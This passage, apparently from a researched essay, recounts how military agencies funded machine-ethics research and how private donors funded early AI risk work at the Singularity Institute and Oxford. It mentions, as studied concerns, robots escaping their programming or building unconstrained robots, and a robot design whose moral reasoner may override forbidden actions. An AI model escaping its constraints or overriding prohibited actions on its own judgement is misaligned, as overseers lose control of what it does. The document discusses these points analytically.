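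The sample was far from representative. Of the respondents, 54% had done robotics research, 89% were men and 86% had a positive attitude to robots. Most had volunteered after seeing an announcement, often in a robotics newsletter or at a robotics conference. When Moshkina and Arkin emailed 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, only 13 replied. The researchers acknowledged the problem and ran statistical tests only on the roboticists' answers, which they thought were least affected by it.

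The skew probably makes the 56% figure too low. Respondents with no background in robotics, policy or the military were the least willing to let an autonomous robot kill. People who disliked the subject may also have dropped out. Of the 87 incomplete responses, 43% stopped where the questions about using soldiers and robots in war began. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate what share of the public would have objected, and it is better evidence of how the groups differed.

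### The Navy's report

The Office of Naval Research paid for a broader study that involved no software. Its two awards went to California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly), where the philosopher Patrick Lin led a group on the ethics of new technology. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) described their work as a preliminary investigation of risk and ethics to inform policymakers, the military, scientists and the public. They wrote that they wanted to guide research on military robots responsibly, not "encumber" it.

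The group was fairly open about why its work might be useful to the Navy. Ignoring the risks of biotech foods had led to a public backlash that slowed the industry, and the group hoped to prevent a similar backlash against military robots. The Andersons had made a milder version of this argument to NSF when they wrote that ethical behaviour would make machines more socially acceptable.

More immediately, Lin and colleagues feared that the deadlines Congress had set for unmanned aircraft and vehicles would encourage the armed forces to use robots that were not ready. In 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon had malfunctioned in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. The following year, press reports claimed that armed robots in Iraq had pointed their guns at friendly troops, though later reports denied this. Yet the Defense Department's plan for unmanned systems from 2007 to 2032 did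 not contain the word "ethics".

Much of the Cal Poly report is about how to program morality. A top-down approach gives the robot general rules, but the group doubted that any fixed set would work in every situation. A bottom-up approach lets the robot learn from experience, but this works best when there is one clear goal, which a battle seldom offers. The group preferred a hybrid that would give the robot the character traits of a good soldier. Until someone could build one, they thought it might be acceptable to program a robot to obey the laws of war and its rules of engagement, as Arkin was doing.

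They took the distinction between top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches from Wendell Wallach of Yale and the philosopher Colin Allen, two of the best-known machine ethicists. According to Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), both were consultants on the project, as was Peter Asaro, who had written on legal responsibility for robots. The Navy therefore funded people who were already shaping machine ethics, and their ideas influenced the advice it received.

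Like Arkin, the group aimed for a robot that behaves at least as ethically as human soldiers. They warned that even this would be difficult, mainly because a robot would have to tell enemy fighters from everyone else. They suggested that in the meantime the armed forces could confine lethal robots to a defined zone, let them attack only machines and weapons, or start with robots that could not kill. They also called for rigorous testing before deployment, clearer legal responsibility for accidents and a better balance between secrecy and public disclosure.

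These recommendations are sensible, and several would reduce the need for machine ethics. A robot that can attack only other machines, for example, has fewer moral decisions to make. In James Moor's terms, such limits produce an implicit ethical agent, whereas the hybrid approach is meant to produce something closer to an explicit one.

The group also considered a danger closer to AI risk research, that robots might escape their programming by learning or by building other robots without the same constraints. They did not expect this "for quite some time", though they thought hacking was a near-term possibility. They pointed out that an enemy might use a kill switch to disable the robot. But they saw no need to pause research, because most of the dangers did not seem imminent and ethicists could study them while engineers carried on. An AI risk researcher would have been less comfortable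 with this, since a distant danger may also take a long time to prevent.

Lin and colleagues knew that defence organisations might use their work as an excuse to press ahead, which is a common objection to military funding. They replied that outsiders would notice if the military ignored its ethicists, and could judge its commitment by how much it spent on robot ethics. By this measure the Army's commitment was slight, since Arkin's grant was about two dollars for every million dollars in the Future Combat Systems budget. The comparison is harsh, because building weapons always costs far more than studying them, but it suggests that the Army was risking little.

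### A model of moral judgement for the Air Force

The Air Force also funded research on moral decisions, though probably for different reasons. Morteza Dehghani, Ken Forbus and two colleagues at Northwestern University wrote MoralDM, a program designed to give the same answers to moral dilemmas as people do. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai et al., 2008) credits a MURI grant from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research.

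In one example, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Diverting the convoy would therefore save a net 900 lives, yet people in the original psychology experiment tended not to do it. MoralDM reproduces this choice by checking for "sacred values", which people refuse to trade against other things. Causing a death violates one, so the program gives less weight to the number of lives saved and favours inaction. It also compares each new dilemma with those it has already solved, which sometimes produces an answer when its rules do not.

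MoralDM matched people's choices in all eight dilemmas in one test and in 11 of 12 in another. These are good results on small sets, but they only show agreement with what people choose, which may not be what they ought to choose. The Andersons had instead used ethicists as their standard. In the convoy example, a utilitarian would say that people chose wrongly and MoralDM reproduced their mistake.

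The Air Force may have been interested in prediction. Dehghani and colleagues planned to work with psychologists and anthropologists to extend MoralDM to different cultures, and a military planner might well want to know what people in another society would refuse to trade away. The Andersons still saw the work as part of their field and included a version of it, *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision Making* (2011), in *Machine Ethics*, the collection they edited.

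By 2014 military interest had spread further. In slides from that August, Arkin mentions work at the Naval Postgraduate School on underwater vehicles and at the Air Force Research Laboratory on moral reasoning in uncrewed aircraft. By then the Office of Naval Research had begun paying for a much larger project on moral competence in robots.

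## What did the Navy's moral competence project produce, and what followed it?

The Navy's project, "Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots", began in 2014 and was worth $7.5 million over five years, about 40 times as much as the Andersons' first two NSF awards combined. Its leader was Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University. The co-investigators were Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, who had used deontic logic at the 2005 symposium. The team also included researchers from Georgetown and Yale, according to the project's Tufts web page. The researchers wanted to work out what moral competence consists of in people and then build some of it into robots.

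### A topic on the Navy's list

The project's money came through MURI, the Defense Department's programme of large university grants. The Office of Naval Research's *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative*, the joint Army, Navy and Air Force call for the 2013 budget year, listed 23 topics. Most, such as random lasers and acoustic metamaterials, were in the physical sciences, but the last of the Navy's eight topics was "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition".

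A team first sent a white paper of up to four pages describing the research, its estimated cost and how it might affect military capabilities. An official called the topic chief then advised the team informally on whether to write a full proposal of up to 25 pages. Only American universities could receive the money, and the work had to be unclassified basic research. Grants ran for three years, with an option to extend them for two more. Most were for $1.25 million to $1.5 million a year, so the moral competence project was at the top of the usual range.

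According to the Department of Defense (2013), the Army and Navy received 193 white papers and 43 full proposals that year and made 15 awards after review by an expert panel. The moral competence project was probably one of the 15. Tufts dates the award to 2014, but the Department of Defense's list of winners from the next competition, *DOD to Award $167 Million in Research Funding* (2014), includes nothing on moral cognition.

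The Andersons needed an exception to outside review to get their first grant. Within a decade, a machine ethics project could win a serious funding competition, although it helped that the Navy had asked for such a project.

### The program officer

Rensselaer's *Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* names the program officer as Paul Bello, who directed the cognitive science programme at the Office of Naval Research. Bello was also a machine ethicist, and had co-written the 2005 symposium paper with Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), by the same three, gives Bringsjord's laboratory as their address and thanks the Air Force's research laboratory for a grant. In *On How to Build a Moral Machine* (2013), Bello and Bringsjord urged machine ethicists to make their theories consistent with the evidence on how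 people form moral judgements. Judging by the title of its topic, the Navy was asking for much the same thing. According to a list from Bringsjord's RAIR Lab, Bello and Bringsjord also published together in 2015, while the project was under way.

Part of the grant therefore went to a long-standing co-author of the official in charge of it. This isn't in itself a sign of favouritism, since a panel reviewed the proposals, Scheutz rather than Bringsjord led the winning team, and most of the qualified people in such a small field had probably worked together. But moral cognition probably wouldn't have made a list that also included random lasers unless someone like Bello worked at the agency.

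In *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, a set of slides for a European conference in October 2013, Bello described the research as a direct response to Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's new policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive can't fully explain the research, because white papers were due on 9 October 2012 and the department did not issue the directive until November. Bello may have known that the directive was coming, or it may have been a convenient justification for research that already interested the Navy.

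The scientific reason is more convincing. Bello described existing systems as "point solutions", which formalised the rules of engagement and the laws of war but lacked anything like moral common sense. Arkin's ethical governor fits this description. In WORLD's *Teaching U.S. military robots right from wrong*, Bello explained that such rules are explicit but do not cover every situation a soldier or robot will face. The talk also included an argument that robots need a model of blame to understand what others think of their choices, according to EUCog's *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere* (2013), a summary by the conference's organisers.

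Bello preferred to talk about disaster relief, search and rescue, and medicine, where even an unarmed robot might have to decide whom to help first. But *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* (Tucker, 2014) quotes him as saying that the Navy could not rule out using such robots in war zones. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told Tucker that scheduling help for wounded soldiers was a good example of what such a system might do, but he would find it "deeply troubling" if the military extended the system to weapons that decide whom to kill. His worry is reasonable, because software that can weigh one obligation against another could be used outside rescue work.

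### What a morally competent robot would need

In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), Malle and Scheutz divided moral competence into four components. Their 2015 paper, *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, explains the components more fully and lists five, because it counts norms and moral vocabulary separately.

Norms range from concrete rules, such as not eating with one's fingers, to abstract values like respect. People apply different norms in an office and a bathroom, and they learn new ones when they enter another culture. A robot would have to do the same, at least in the places where it works. It would also need a moral vocabulary, with words for norms, violations and responses to violations, such as blaming and forgiving.

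**Moral cognition and affect.** A robot should notice when someone breaks a norm and be able to judge how much blame that person deserves. When told that Sharon took a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, about 75% of people judge that she did it intentionally. They become surer if they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, but change their minds if they learn that she forgot to take the shirt off after trying it on. A robot would need to revise its judgement in the same way. Malle and Scheutz doubted that it would need emotions to do so, though they thought a robot that spoke coldly about someone hitting a child might upset people.

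**Decision and action.** The robot has to let norms guide its choices. Malle and Scheutz saw moral decisions as ordinary decisions constrained by norms, and argued that a robot can make them without metaphysical free will. It has to be able to consider its options, choose one for reasons and learn from blame.

For **moral communication**, a robot should be able to explain its actions. People will expect reasons that justify a deliberate norm violation, or causes that excuse an accidental one. The robot may also have to withhold some criticism, because people regard robots as low in status and may not welcome correction from one.

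This view was much broader than that of the Andersons and Arkin, who had concentrated on decisions. The Andersons also took their standard from ethicists, whereas Malle and Scheutz listed what ordinary people expect of one another and said that their framework does not determine what "true" moral competence is. A robot could therefore satisfy everyone around it and still do wrong if those people had bad norms.

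Sharkey objected that a robot with ethical rules "won't really care", because moral agency requires knowing what it means to suffer. Malle and Scheutz thought that caring shows in behaviour, such as a willingness to attend to people and help them. If a robot reliably reduced other people's pain by reasoning carefully about it, they expected few people to deny that it was acting morally. That standard seems good enough for a rescue robot. Sharkey's objection is stronger when something goes wrong, because people might blame a machine that cannot mind being blamed and excuse those who deployed it.

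### When a robot's obligations conflict

Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), described a robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home. The patient wakes in terrible pain and asks for medication. The robot must get a supervisor's permission before giving any, but the connection is down. It knows that the medicine would be harmless. In deontic logic, where O means "it is obligatory that", the robot has two rules:

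- if it has no permission, O(not give the medicine)
- if the patient is in pain, O(give the medicine)

Both conditions hold, so the robot ought to give the medicine and ought not to give it. Scheutz and Malle suggested that it might resolve the conflict by using the principle that "ought" implies "can". The robot cannot reach the supervisor, so it cannot be obliged to get permission, and it may then also drop the rule against acting without permission. This last step is doubtful, because the robot can still obey that rule by withholding the medicine. The logic implies that one obligation must be dropped, but it doesn't determine which one.

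Their software did not depend on this argument. They modified the part of Scheutz's robot control system, DIARC, that carries out scripts, which are sequences of actions leading to a goal. The modified program works as follows:

1. Before each action, it checks whether the action is on a list of forbidden ones, which can vary with the context.
2. If so, it searches for a permitted alternative, which may mean making a whole new plan.
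3. If there is no alternative, it consults a separate "moral reasoner", if the robot has one, on whether refusing to act would be worse than acting.
4. If the reasoner recommends an override, the robot performs the forbidden action. Otherwise the script fails.

The program also records what it did, including any alternatives and overrides it considered. It can break a rule for a good enough reason, whereas Arkin's governor blocked forbidden actions. That makes it more useful in the patient's case and more dangerous if the reasoner is wrong. The paper did not specify the hardest part, which is how the reasoner would reach its answer.

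A second change let people forbid outcomes as well as actions, since it is easier to tell a robot not to let a patient become dehydrated than to list everything that might cause dehydration. The program then has to work out whether a goal would lead to a forbidden outcome, and this reasoning might never finish. Scheutz and Malle did not yet know how best to limit the reasoning.

A robot whose script fails should also be able to tell its user why. In "Sorry, I can't do that", one of the project's publications, Gordon Briggs and Scheutz discuss how a robot should reject an order.

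### Two soldiers and one health pack

Bringsjord's group worked on the deeper reasoning. In its design, every decision goes through a very fast ethical check, which the project's web page compares to the technology behind Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer. If the check finds a problem, the robot switches to slower and more expressive logics. Bringsjord argued that this is necessary because no finite set of rules can anticipate everything that happens in war. In Rensselaer's example, a robot carrying urgent medication to a field hospital comes across a Marine with a broken thigh bone. It has to decide whether to stop and, if so, whether it may apply traction, which causes extreme pain, to prevent fatal bleeding.

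The group demonstrated a simpler case in PAGI World, a two-dimensional simulation it had built. A robot is obliged to give health packs to injured soldiers, but it finds two injured soldiers and has only one pack. Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu had shown why this might be a problem. When they gave a robot a very simple morality and a choice between saving two people, it became so indecisive that it saved neither.

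The RAIR Lab's robot represents its obligations in a formal language called the Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus. It uses these to recognise that it faces a dilemma, then looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack in half. If it finds one that would satisfy its obligations well enough, it carries that out. Otherwise, it forces itself to choose one of the soldiers.

A coin toss would also have prevented the paralysis, but the logic lets the robot identify the conflict, look for a way around it and, at least in principle, produce a proof that justifies its action. The demonstration was easy in other respects, because the programmers had supplied the obligations and the robot was in a simulation, where it did not have to use its own sensors to find out who was hurt or how badly.

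The same group found that even simple orders can be hard for a robot to interpret. A commander might say, "If you need the med kit, it will be at location bravo." A program that takes this literally will store a conditional, as though the kit were at bravo only when the robot needed it. A person understands that the kit is there anyway. The group worked on a way for the robot to draw the same conclusion, an ability that a robot medic would need even though it has little to do with ethics.

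Another demonstration involved three robots, two of which had received "dumbing pills" that prevented them from speaking. When asked which pill it had received, the third robot said that it did not know, then inferred from having spoken that it had received the placebo. The group presented this as passing a human test of self-consciousness. But a program could draw the same inference from a record of its own output, so passing the test is weak evidence of what most people would call self-awareness.

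### What people expect of robots

Malle's side of the project tested what people think a robot ought to do. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) reported two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read about a dilemma in which an agent, either a human or a robot, could sacrifice one person for the good of many, then judged whether the action was permissible, whether it was wrong and how much blame the agent deserved. Malle and colleagues described this as the first comparison of its kind.

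Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one person for the others, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. Most thought a human was permitted to make the sacrifice, but they blamed a human who made it more than one who did nothing.

This was perhaps the project's most useful finding, and the paper won an award at the field's main conference. The finding means that a robot can't learn how to behave just by studying how people judge one another, because people may judge the robot by different norms. It is also a problem for the plan to model human moral competence and copy it into a machine, because a robot that copied human reluctance to sacrifice someone would attract more blame than the human it imitated.

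The result does not necessarily conflict with Moshkina and Arkin's survey, in which most respondents did not want an autonomous robot to take life in war, because the situations were very different. In Malle's dilemma people would come to harm whatever the robot did, whereas a robot soldier would be there because someone had chosen to send it. Both studies concerned imaginary robots, so neither shows how people would react to a real death. Malle, Scheutz and two colleagues later studied how a robot's appearance affects such judgements.

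### After five years

Tufts lists nearly 50 publications from 2014 to 2019 on the project's page. Their topics range from the ethics of touch to learning tasks from spoken instructions, and many are only loosely about morality. Several later papers are about learning norms or resolving conflicts between norms when outcomes are uncertain. One workshop paper from 2017 is about value alignment, a phrase more familiar from AI risk research.

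The move towards learning made sense. Malle and Scheutz concluded in *Learning How to Behave* (2019) that programmers could not write down the whole network of human norms in advance, so robots would have to learn norms and keep updating them. They also wrote that current robots had "at best rudimentary moral competence". The project was originally meant to end with demanding demonstrations of robots acting ethically amid conflicting goals and values. It did better at finding out what people expect of a moral robot than at building one, since by the researchers' own account robots were still a long way from the general competence that Bello had wanted.

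Five years was probably too short to work out what human morality consists of. When the project started, Brown University noted in its introduction to an interview with Malle that scientists did not agree on the question, and Malle did not expect a single algorithm to capture human moral reasoning. It would be unfair to blame the team for not solving this, though the Navy might reasonably have wondered how soon it could use any of the work.

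### ASIMOV

DARPA later took up the subject with a different aim. In December 2024 it announced seven contracts under a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, or ASIMOV, after the science fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics (DARPA, 2024). The contractors are to develop benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to deal with it. They are not supposed to build weapons or write algorithms for autonomous systems.

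To do this, the contractors are developing software that generates many versions of a scenario at increasing levels of difficulty. For example, an enemy vehicle might first appear on an empty road, then next to a bus, and then with a prisoner inside. The people who test military systems could use the results to decide how far to trust a particular weapon. Bello's 2013 slides had listed rigorous testing of autonomous systems among the department's needs, and ASIMOV addresses that need more directly than the Navy's project did.

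It is unclear whether anyone can measure ethical difficulty in this way. One scenario may be hard because the facts are uncertain and another because two duties conflict. A weapon might handle the first well and the second badly, and a single score would not show this difference. Someone also has to decide what makes one case harder than another. The philosopher Peter Asaro, who had consulted on the Navy's 2008 report, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative" and that people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them. This is a better argument against giving a weapon a conscience than against testing its behavior, because a weapon does not need a character to be tested.

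DARPA defines military operational values as the principles that guide military personnel during operations, and says that adherence to the commander's intent is a key part of the work. Malle and Scheutz, by contrast, had wanted robots to follow a community's norms, and Scheutz had studied how a robot should refuse an order. A benchmark that rewards obedience could penalise a robot for refusing an unlawful order, unless the contractors assume that a commander never intends an unlawful order.

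T. J. Klausutis, the programme manager at DARPA, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at the agency, told The New Republic that it would be useful just to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. If the contractors fail for clear reasons, the Defense Department will at least have learned not to rely on such scores.

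The New Republic reported a budget of $5 million for 2024, with $22 million to follow in 2025. These planned sums total more than three times the Navy's five-year award. Much of the money was for companies. The contractors are CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, the research center of RTX (formerly Raytheon), and the University of New South Wales in Australia. A philosopher on a rejected team compared the choice of Raytheon to a headline from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, because the company would be working out the ethics of weapons it was going to make. Asaro was less surprised, and said that military contractors already decide such things.

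The New Republic also suggested that DARPA may have split the money because its leaders expected the research to fail. That inference seems weak, since DARPA often pays several teams to try different approaches to the same problem.

The university contract is the closest to earlier machine ethics. The University of New South Wales shares it with Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*. Deane-Peter Baker, of the humanities school at New South Wales's Canberra campus, leads the project, "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", with colleagues in law, psychology, engineering and computing. Baker said international discussion of autonomous weapons had been very general, and the team wanted a way to evaluate whether a particular system is ethically ready for the battlefield.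 DARPA says the work will be public and that it intends to let anyone test and use the resulting tools. If it does, outsiders will be able to check how Lockheed Martin and RTX decide that one scenario is harder than another.

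## Who paid for AI risk research before 2015?

Private donors paid for nearly all AI risk research before 2015. No program officer like Ephraim Glinert or Paul Bello took it up, and for most of this period its main organisation, the Singularity Institute, depended on a few rich people. The most important was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. The institute became MIRI in 2013 and received most of its large gifts after 2015.

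### From the founders to Thiel

The institute began accepting donations in April 2001, nine months after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it. It is unclear how much the Atkinses gave. They do not appear in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, but that list leaves out anyone who did not want recognition. *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of the institute's tax filings by an outsider who had already pledged to donate, reports that the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants from 2002 to 2005. The institute told the tax authorities that no public funds went into these grants because he was an officer. If "public" meant donations from outsiders, an insider must have paid, and the Atkinses seem the most likely candidates.

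The sums were small. The institute had about $32,000 at the end of 2004, and it had already abandoned its first big project, a programming language called Flare that was supposed to help build a superhuman AI. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. That December, Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 of donations, and other donors gave the full amount within two months, according to Timelines. The move brought the institute closer to people with fortunes from technology, though it may not have been what won Thiel over.

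In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, and these three gifts made up most of that year's donations. MIRI's list also omits Zahra, a major early donor.

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. According to his published notes (Karnofsky 2011), they put the past year's income at $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel had given $250,000, or between a third and a half. These were rough figures, but the tax filings also show heavy reliance on large donors. *SIAI* describes this as a surprise, because its author had expected to find many small donors.

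### Early money and lifetime totals

As of April 2026, MIRI lists lifetime totals of $1,627,000 for the Thiel Foundation and $1,631,447 for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Thiel apparently stopped giving in 2015, so nearly all of his money came in the early years. Tallinn was still giving in the past five years, and his total may include matching funds that his gifts attracted. The list does not show how much of Tallinn's total came before 2015.

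The three largest donors on the list, Open Philanthropy, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have given $24.7 million between them, all of it after 2015. The tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* are a better guide to the early budget, at least from 2010:

| Year | Donations | Income from the Singularity Summit and other programmes | Spending |
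|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,000 | $159,000 | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $664,000 | $282,000 | $956,000 |
| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 | $1,314,000 |
| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 | $702,000 |
| 2014 | $1,238,000 | $7,000 | $948,000 |

Donations over these five years came to about $5 million. In 2021 alone, MIRI received $25.8 million.

Even if Thiel had given his entire $1.6 million between 2010 and 2015, it would have been just under a quarter of the donations in those six years. His money probably mattered most before 2010, when $100,000 was a large part of the institute's budget.

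Other donors gradually became more important. From December 2010 to January 2011, Tallinn and Edwin Evans matched up to $125,000 of donations. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and had found nobody. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) instead traces Tallinn's concern to his early investment in the AI company DeepMind. This is doubtful because DeepMind was founded only in 2010, and Tallinn was already raising money for the institute by the end of that year.

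In the summer of 2015, MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors in a single fundraiser (Soares 2015). The average was about $2,400 per donor, though a few large gifts probably made up much of the total.

### What the donors got

Most of the money went on staff and visiting fellows. In early 2011 the institute spent about $500,000 a year, including salaries of $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for its president, Michael Vassar, and $36,000 for the researcher Anna Salamon. A visiting fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. The fellows got room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month.

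Yudkowsky spent much of this time writing about how to reason well. In 2003 he had hoped that a book on rationality would attract "extremely bright programmers" to the institute. Instead he wrote a long series of essays, known as the Sequences, which he finished in 2009. They became the basis of LessWrong, a discussion site he started that year, where many of the visiting fellows first discovered the institute. Several of the larger donors first came across it through his fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Donations therefore paid for writing that brought in staff and more donors, which was a reasonable investment if the institute eventually did the research.

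The Singularity Summit, an annual conference on future technology, was the institute's most public activity. Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil helped to start it at Stanford in May 2006. Admission was free until 2008. The 2007 event cost about $102,000, but by 2010 the Summit was making a small surplus. The institute sold it to Singularity University, a separate organisation, in December 2012.

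Some of the money went towards building AI. In 2008 the institute made a grant to help found OpenCog, an open-source software project led by the institute's director of research, Ben Goertzel. Although the institute warned about the dangers of AI, the mission on its tax forms at the time was to develop a safe general AI. The institute later put less emphasis on OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

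Full-time mathematical research came last. In April 2013 MIRI announced that it would do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI, its name for AI with goals that are good for people. One main question was how a program could keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal. MIRI held four workshops on logic, probability and reflection between November 2012 and September 2013. Without a Summit to run, it spent about half as much in 2013 as in 2012.

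By mid-2015 the institute's research team had three people. Soares reports that they had published five papers at four conferences in the previous year, along with about ten technical reports. This was a respectable output for a team that size, but donors had supported the institute for over a decade before it had such a team.

### Why GiveWell would not recommend the institute

GiveWell's followers kept asking for its opinion of the institute. In the blog post *Singularity Summit* (GiveWell, 2010), Karnofsky wrote that he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, though he then knew the subject only from two blogs and a conversation with Vassar. His full assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), was the first detailed one by a potential funder. In it, he raised three objections to the institute's ideas.

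Karnofsky argued that even an AI with a "Friendly" goal would be dangerous. He imagined that the institute had built a very powerful one, and that 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked the theory behind it. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment before everything depended on it.

**The institute had neglected a safer kind of AI.** Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents. Both start with the same calculation:

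find the action A that would maximise P, given the data D

A tool shows the user the action it has selected and explains the result, whereas an agent carries out the action itself. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the user decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought that a general AI could work the same way, and that people could use it to help solve the safety problem before anyone built an agent.

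Karnofsky thought the theory would probably turn out to be irrelevant, because AI might develop in unforeseen ways or specialised AI might change the world first. He thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky was just as worried about the organisation. It published little, and its staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, against a budget of $541,080. He also doubted that Thiel, the institute's most important donor, agreed with it. Thiel's talks at the Summits suggested that he favoured faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky thought Thiel might be giving because of the Summit, or to encourage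 interest in ambitious technology. If so, Thiel was not giving to support the work the institute considered most important.

Karnofsky rejected the argument, made by some supporters, that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Yudkowsky and Vassar rejected it too. Karnofsky thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, but he advised donors who cared about it to put their money into a fund for future grants. He expected withholding money from the institute to do more for its mission than donating would, partly because this would encourage the institute to improve.

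Luke Muehlhauser, executive director since November 2011, had read a draft and agreed with many of the complaints, especially those about past management. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he wrote that two former employees had stolen the money, that courts had ordered them to repay it, and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly. He said the institute had concentrated on building a movement because a proper research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. This defence seems fair, since the institute had spent less than $1 million in 2011.

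Muehlhauser was less willing to concede the point about tools. Following Yudkowsky, he argued that a tool could also go wrong in hidden ways, so its designers would need the same experts, people who can look at a system's mathematics and see what it would do in the world. He added that even if the first six teams built only tools, a seventh might build an agent, because agents are powerful. Karnofsky had already replied that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory anyway. Muehlhauser's argument has held up better. A developer may build an agent because it is more useful, without being reckless, and companies have since done so.

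The assessment did no obvious financial damage. Donations rose by about half in 2012 and by another third in 2013, though a recommendation from GiveWell might have brought in much more. It is also unclear how much Karnofsky changed the institute. Its move to research in 2013 addressed one of his main complaints, but Muehlhauser had begun making changes before the assessment appeared.

The essay may have mattered more for later funding. Karnofsky thanked Cari Tuna, one of the two people whose fortune would later support Open Philanthropy, for comments on a draft, so she had already read the case against the institute. Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy when it made a grant to MIRI in 2016.

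### Oxford and Cambridge

The Future of Humanity Institute started in 2005 with money from James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing, and the Bright Horizons Foundation. Nick Bostrom and his colleagues there worked on much more than AI, including human enhancement and other catastrophic risks. In July 2012 Muehlhauser reported that the institute had concentrated on AI risk for the past nine months and would do so for at least another year. Only part of its early budget therefore counts as money for AI risk research. Tallinn and Elon Musk were among its later donors, according to Kahn, and the European Research Council, a public funder, eventually gave Bostrom a grant.

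Muehlhauser thought the Oxford institute had more credibility and his own more freedom. Bostrom agreed, saying that a university could more easily hire postdoctoral researchers and reach policymakers, while the Singularity Institute could more easily hire people with unusual backgrounds. The two organisations worked closely together and had reason to be polite about each other, but their output fits this description. Oxford produced peer-reviewed papers and *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press book with chapters by Yudkowsky. The Singularity Institute also paid for Harry Potter fan fiction, which a philosophy department probably would not have done.

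Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Timelines dates to 2013. Kahn does not report how much Tallinn gave the centre in its first years, but it was too new to have paid for much AI risk research before 2015. Tallinn gave to both university groups as well as the Singularity Institute, so the university groups were not fully independent of the institute's donors.

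### Why didn't government agencies pay?

No government agency appears on MIRI's donor list, and the institute may have applied for few or no government grants. *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an early draft of the tax analysis, listed grant writing as an easy way to raise more money and suggested that LessWrong readers look for suitable grants and apply for them. Its author was an outsider and could have missed earlier applications, but the staff did not mention public grants when they described their finances to Karnofsky. One of them, Jasen Murray, said that one attraction of a proposed new research group was that its scientists would not have to worry about grant applications.

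The Singularity Institute also had few programmes it could have used. MURI grants went only to American universities, which ruled out Oxford and Cambridge too. NSF's small exploratory grants look more promising, since they needed no outside review. But the Andersons had promised a symposium and two prototype programs in return for theirs, while the institute wanted to prepare for a machine that nobody knew how to build. A logician at a university might have won a small grant to study self-modifying programs, but that would have paid for only a fraction of the institute's work.

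Credentials were probably another obstacle. Karnofsky complained in 2011 that the institute had few publications, all in philosophy, and no patents or commercial products. An NSF panel would probably have had similar doubts. The staff were trying to publish more in academic journals but worried that spreading knowledge useful for building general AI could be dangerous. Reviewers would have found it hard to judge a research group that might keep its most important results secret.

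In 2015, MIRI researchers received money from four grants in an open competition funded mainly by Musk, and led two of the four projects. By then they could win grants when a funder asked for work on their subject. Their success is weaker evidence of their chances ten years earlier, when they had no mathematical research team and few papers.

Agencies keep their refusals private, so a few failed applications may be unrecorded. The most likely explanation is that the Singularity Institute seldom applied, because private donors let it change direction freely and no agency was asking for its kind of work. The Oxford institute had the academic standing that the Singularity Institute lacked, so its early applications to public funders would better show whether credentials were the main problem, but they do not seem to be on record.

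## How did Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy change AI risk funding after 2015?

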